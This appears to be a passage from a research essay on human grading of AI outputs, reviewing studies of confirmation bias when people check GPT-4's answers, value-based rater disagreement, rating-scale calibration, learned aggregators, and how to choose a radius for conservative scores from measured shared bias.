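In a preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who talked to it did significantly worse, at 69%. Those who first read the model's arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the longer version of the paper, also reports that people's odds on the model's answer rose on average by a factor of about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong.

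In the main experiment, which gave people more time and better tools, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, they gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer, researched online for about 20 minutes, and gave a final probability. They knew the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 75% of the questions. About half of the freelancers also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

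The list didn't help. Participants were right 73% of the time with it and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The odds they assigned to the correct answer rose by a factor of about 3.2 between the first and last estimates, enough to go from 50% to 76%. The list made this factor about 15% smaller. Experts who examined the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of the suggested research questions would point a non-expert towards the right answer.

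On those twelve questions, participants became more confident in the wrong answer after reading it, and more confident again after researching it. If people weigh evidence correctly, research should lower their log-odds on wrong answers on average, but here the average rose. A rise can be reasonable in an individual case, because finding nothing against an answer is weak evidence for it. Participants' comments suggest that they treated a lack of contradiction as confirmation, on subjects where they might not have recognised a contradiction. Twelve questions are too few to estimate how large the effect would be elsewhere.

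The spread of the scores suggests that participants often made the same mistakes. If everyone had a 74% chance of getting each question right, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. In the group without the list, the standard deviation was only 4 points. Scores vary this little when people tend to get the same questions right and wrong. For example, if everyone copied GPT-4, they would all score 75%.

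If five people are each right 73% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right about 87% of the time. A panel whose members all accept the same model's answer is right 75% of the time, whatever its size. The longer paper includes ten people who worked without GPT-4, and they also averaged 73%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. Some questions were harder than others, so their errors probably weren't fully independent either, and 87% is optimistic.

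Better procedures may reduce this kind of bias. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025), debates between AI systems improved judges' accuracy on COVID-19 claims by up to 15.2% among those with mainstream beliefs and by 4.7% among sceptics who had started out wrong. Recchia and colleagues warn that their null results apply only to the simple procedures they tested.

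### Disagreement between groups

In some studies, raters disagree because they have different values. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a language model's responses to prompts about gender. Each person rated five responses on five qualities, including toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. When several people rated the same response on the same quality, they disagreed about 85% of the time.

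Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did, and conservatives as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe differences in the odds of a higher rating.

If so, the groups are close together in Wasserstein distance. On a five-point scale, the distance between two groups' ratings is the sum of the differences in the share of ratings above each of the four steps. An 18% reduction in odds changes a share by at most 5 percentage points, so men's and women's toxicity ratings differ by at most about 0.2 points. The largest difference Ali and colleagues report is that people aged 51 to 60 found the responses 40.6% less helpful than younger people did, which corresponds to at most about 0.5 points. People within each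 group also disagreed widely. In the groups they compared, a standard measure of agreement (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) was between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity.

Graders can disagree without any of them making an error. If a joke about women offends one rater and not another, both ratings can accurately reflect how they reacted. A grader who misread the joke would change the rating after rereading it, but rereading would not resolve a disagreement about values. A Wasserstein ball does not distinguish between these two sources of disagreement.

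When graders' values differ, the developer has to decide whose ratings should count and by how much. If men make up 70% of a panel but half of the users, the developer can correct the imbalance by weighting the ratings, without optimising for a worst case. With a distance of at most 0.2 points between men's and women's ratings, leaving the imbalance uncorrected would shift the average toxicity rating by at most 0.04 points.

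Ali and colleagues also trained seven language models with DPO on the toxicity ratings, combining the ratings in five ways. GPT-4o-mini, another language model, scored the results. The table shows how much toxicity changed from before this training, pooled over the seven models.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating, rounded | −0.229 |
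| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | −0.039 |

The paper reports that preserving disagreement by keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did (first row versus third). Simply averaging the ratings achieved most of that gain, reducing toxicity about 45% more than majority voting.

The amount of data probably explains the last row, because raters seldom fully agreed. It doesn't explain why averaging did so much better than using the first rater, since both rules leave one rating per response. Majority voting was barely better than using the first rater, perhaps because three raters using a five-point scale often have no majority. Ali and colleagues didn't test the median, and the result for majority voting may not hold for it, because ratings such as 1, 3 and 5 have a median but no majority.

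A rule could also lower toxicity by making a model more cautious than any of the raters wanted, so lower toxicity doesn't necessarily mean greater fidelity to them. GPT-4o-mini's scores agreed with human experts' judgements 85% of the time.

### Personal rating scales

Graders can also break the method's assumption that a score means the same thing whoever gives it. Suppose one grader gives five answers 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and another gives the same answers, in the same order, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The middle answer gets a 5 and an 8, which looks like disagreement even though the graders rank all five answers identically. A Wasserstein ball around those two scores needs a radius of 1.5 to include a panel in which both graders gave 6.5.

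Raban converts such scores to a common scale without a worst-case step, using the Wasserstein barycentre of the graders' distributions. In this example, averaging the graders' scores rank by rank gives a common scale of 4.5, 5.5, 6.5, 7.5 and 8.5. The method then replaces each score with the value at the same rank on this scale, so the first grader's 7 becomes 8.5 and the second's becomes 5.5. Finally, it averages the converted scores for each answer.

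This gives the same result as a plain average if graders agree on the order, but the averages bunch together if they disagree. For example, an answer that one grader ranks first and the other ranks second gets an 8, even if it is the best answer overall. A second step spreads the averages over the common scale again without changing their order, which gives the best answer 8.5.

One of Raban's examples shows why adding graders doesn't correct the error in a plain average. In this example, graders may stretch a common scale around its midpoint or reverse it. If 80% use the scale correctly and 20% reverse it, the average shows only 60% of the true difference between two answers, however many graders there are. The average still ranks the answers correctly, but comparing their scores with a fixed threshold could give the wrong result. The second step restores the full difference.

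If 60% of graders reversed the scale, the average would rank the answers in the wrong order, and the second step would stretch the gaps between them to full size without correcting the order. Raban therefore has to assume that the graders' combined preferences put the answers in the right order, and points out that the ratings would not reveal it if every grader reversed the order. They would not reveal shared leniency either, because the common scale is an average of the graders' own scales. In practice, each grader must also have rated enough answers of similar quality to those the others rated. Otherwise, a grader's low scores may reflect poor answers rather than harsh grading.

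### What simple averaging leaves out

Individual habits also help explain why the learned aggregator of Kagrecha and colleagues needed fewer people than averaging on fine-grained scales. If a developer wants to know what share of a population would give an answer 5 or less, averaging counts the panel members who did so, which treats a 6 and a 10 the same. A learned aggregator can use the difference, and it can also learn that a 6 from a usually harsh grader predicts higher scores from other people. Yes-or-no answers lack this detail, which fits the finding that averaging did about as well as the learned aggregator on them.

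The advantage was smaller when the goal was to predict which way other people would choose, which is closer to what a reward model does. The learned aggregator then needed 29% fewer people on a five-point scale and 36% fewer on an eleven-point scale. It also needs extra scores for training, which reduces the saving. In Kagrecha and colleagues' example, averaging 20 scores for each of 10,000 items takes 200,000 scores. The learned aggregator takes 14 per item plus 20 for each of 1,000 training items, or 160,000 in total, so the saving falls from 30% to 20%.

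The test used the answers of one half of a group to predict those of the other half, so any bias common to the whole group would appear in both the predictions and the answers used to check them. The results show how well a few graders can stand in for a larger group, but not whether the larger group's answers are correct.

### Data for choosing a radius

None of these studies shows how often most graders share a bias. Zhang and colleagues come closest, but they had only one combined label per summary, so they couldn't count how many raters missed each error. Recchia and colleagues have individual answers, so one could count how many participants accepted each of GPT-4's wrong answers. But they chose questions that most people would find very difficult, so the count wouldn't represent ordinary grading. The other two sets of ratings have no correct answers to compare with, so a bias that everyone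 shared would look like agreement.

A developer could measure shared bias by recording each grader's scores separately and asking careful reviewers to rescore a random sample of outputs. The reviewers shouldn't see the original scores or an AI judge's verdict. The developer could then count the outputs on which more than half of the graders were wrong in the same direction by more than, say, one point. If this happened on 14% of 200 outputs, the estimate would have a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. If it never happened in 200 outputs, the true rate would probably be below 1.5%.

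The developer can also use this sample to set a radius for the conservative score. For each of the 200 outputs, the developer subtracts the reviewers' score from the panel's mean, then sorts the differences from smallest to largest. If a new output comes from the same source and is graded by the same kind of panel, there is at least a 95% chance that its difference will be no larger than the 191st. Using the 191st difference as the radius (or zero, if it is negative) covers both noise and shared bias.

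This radius suits an output chosen at random. For outputs chosen for having the highest score, the developer could estimate a separate radius by having reviewers rescore a sample of past winners. Both estimates depend on the reviewers being less biased than the panel. If the reviewers like confident answers as much as the panel does, their scores will be close to the panel's, and both radii will be small despite the shared bias.
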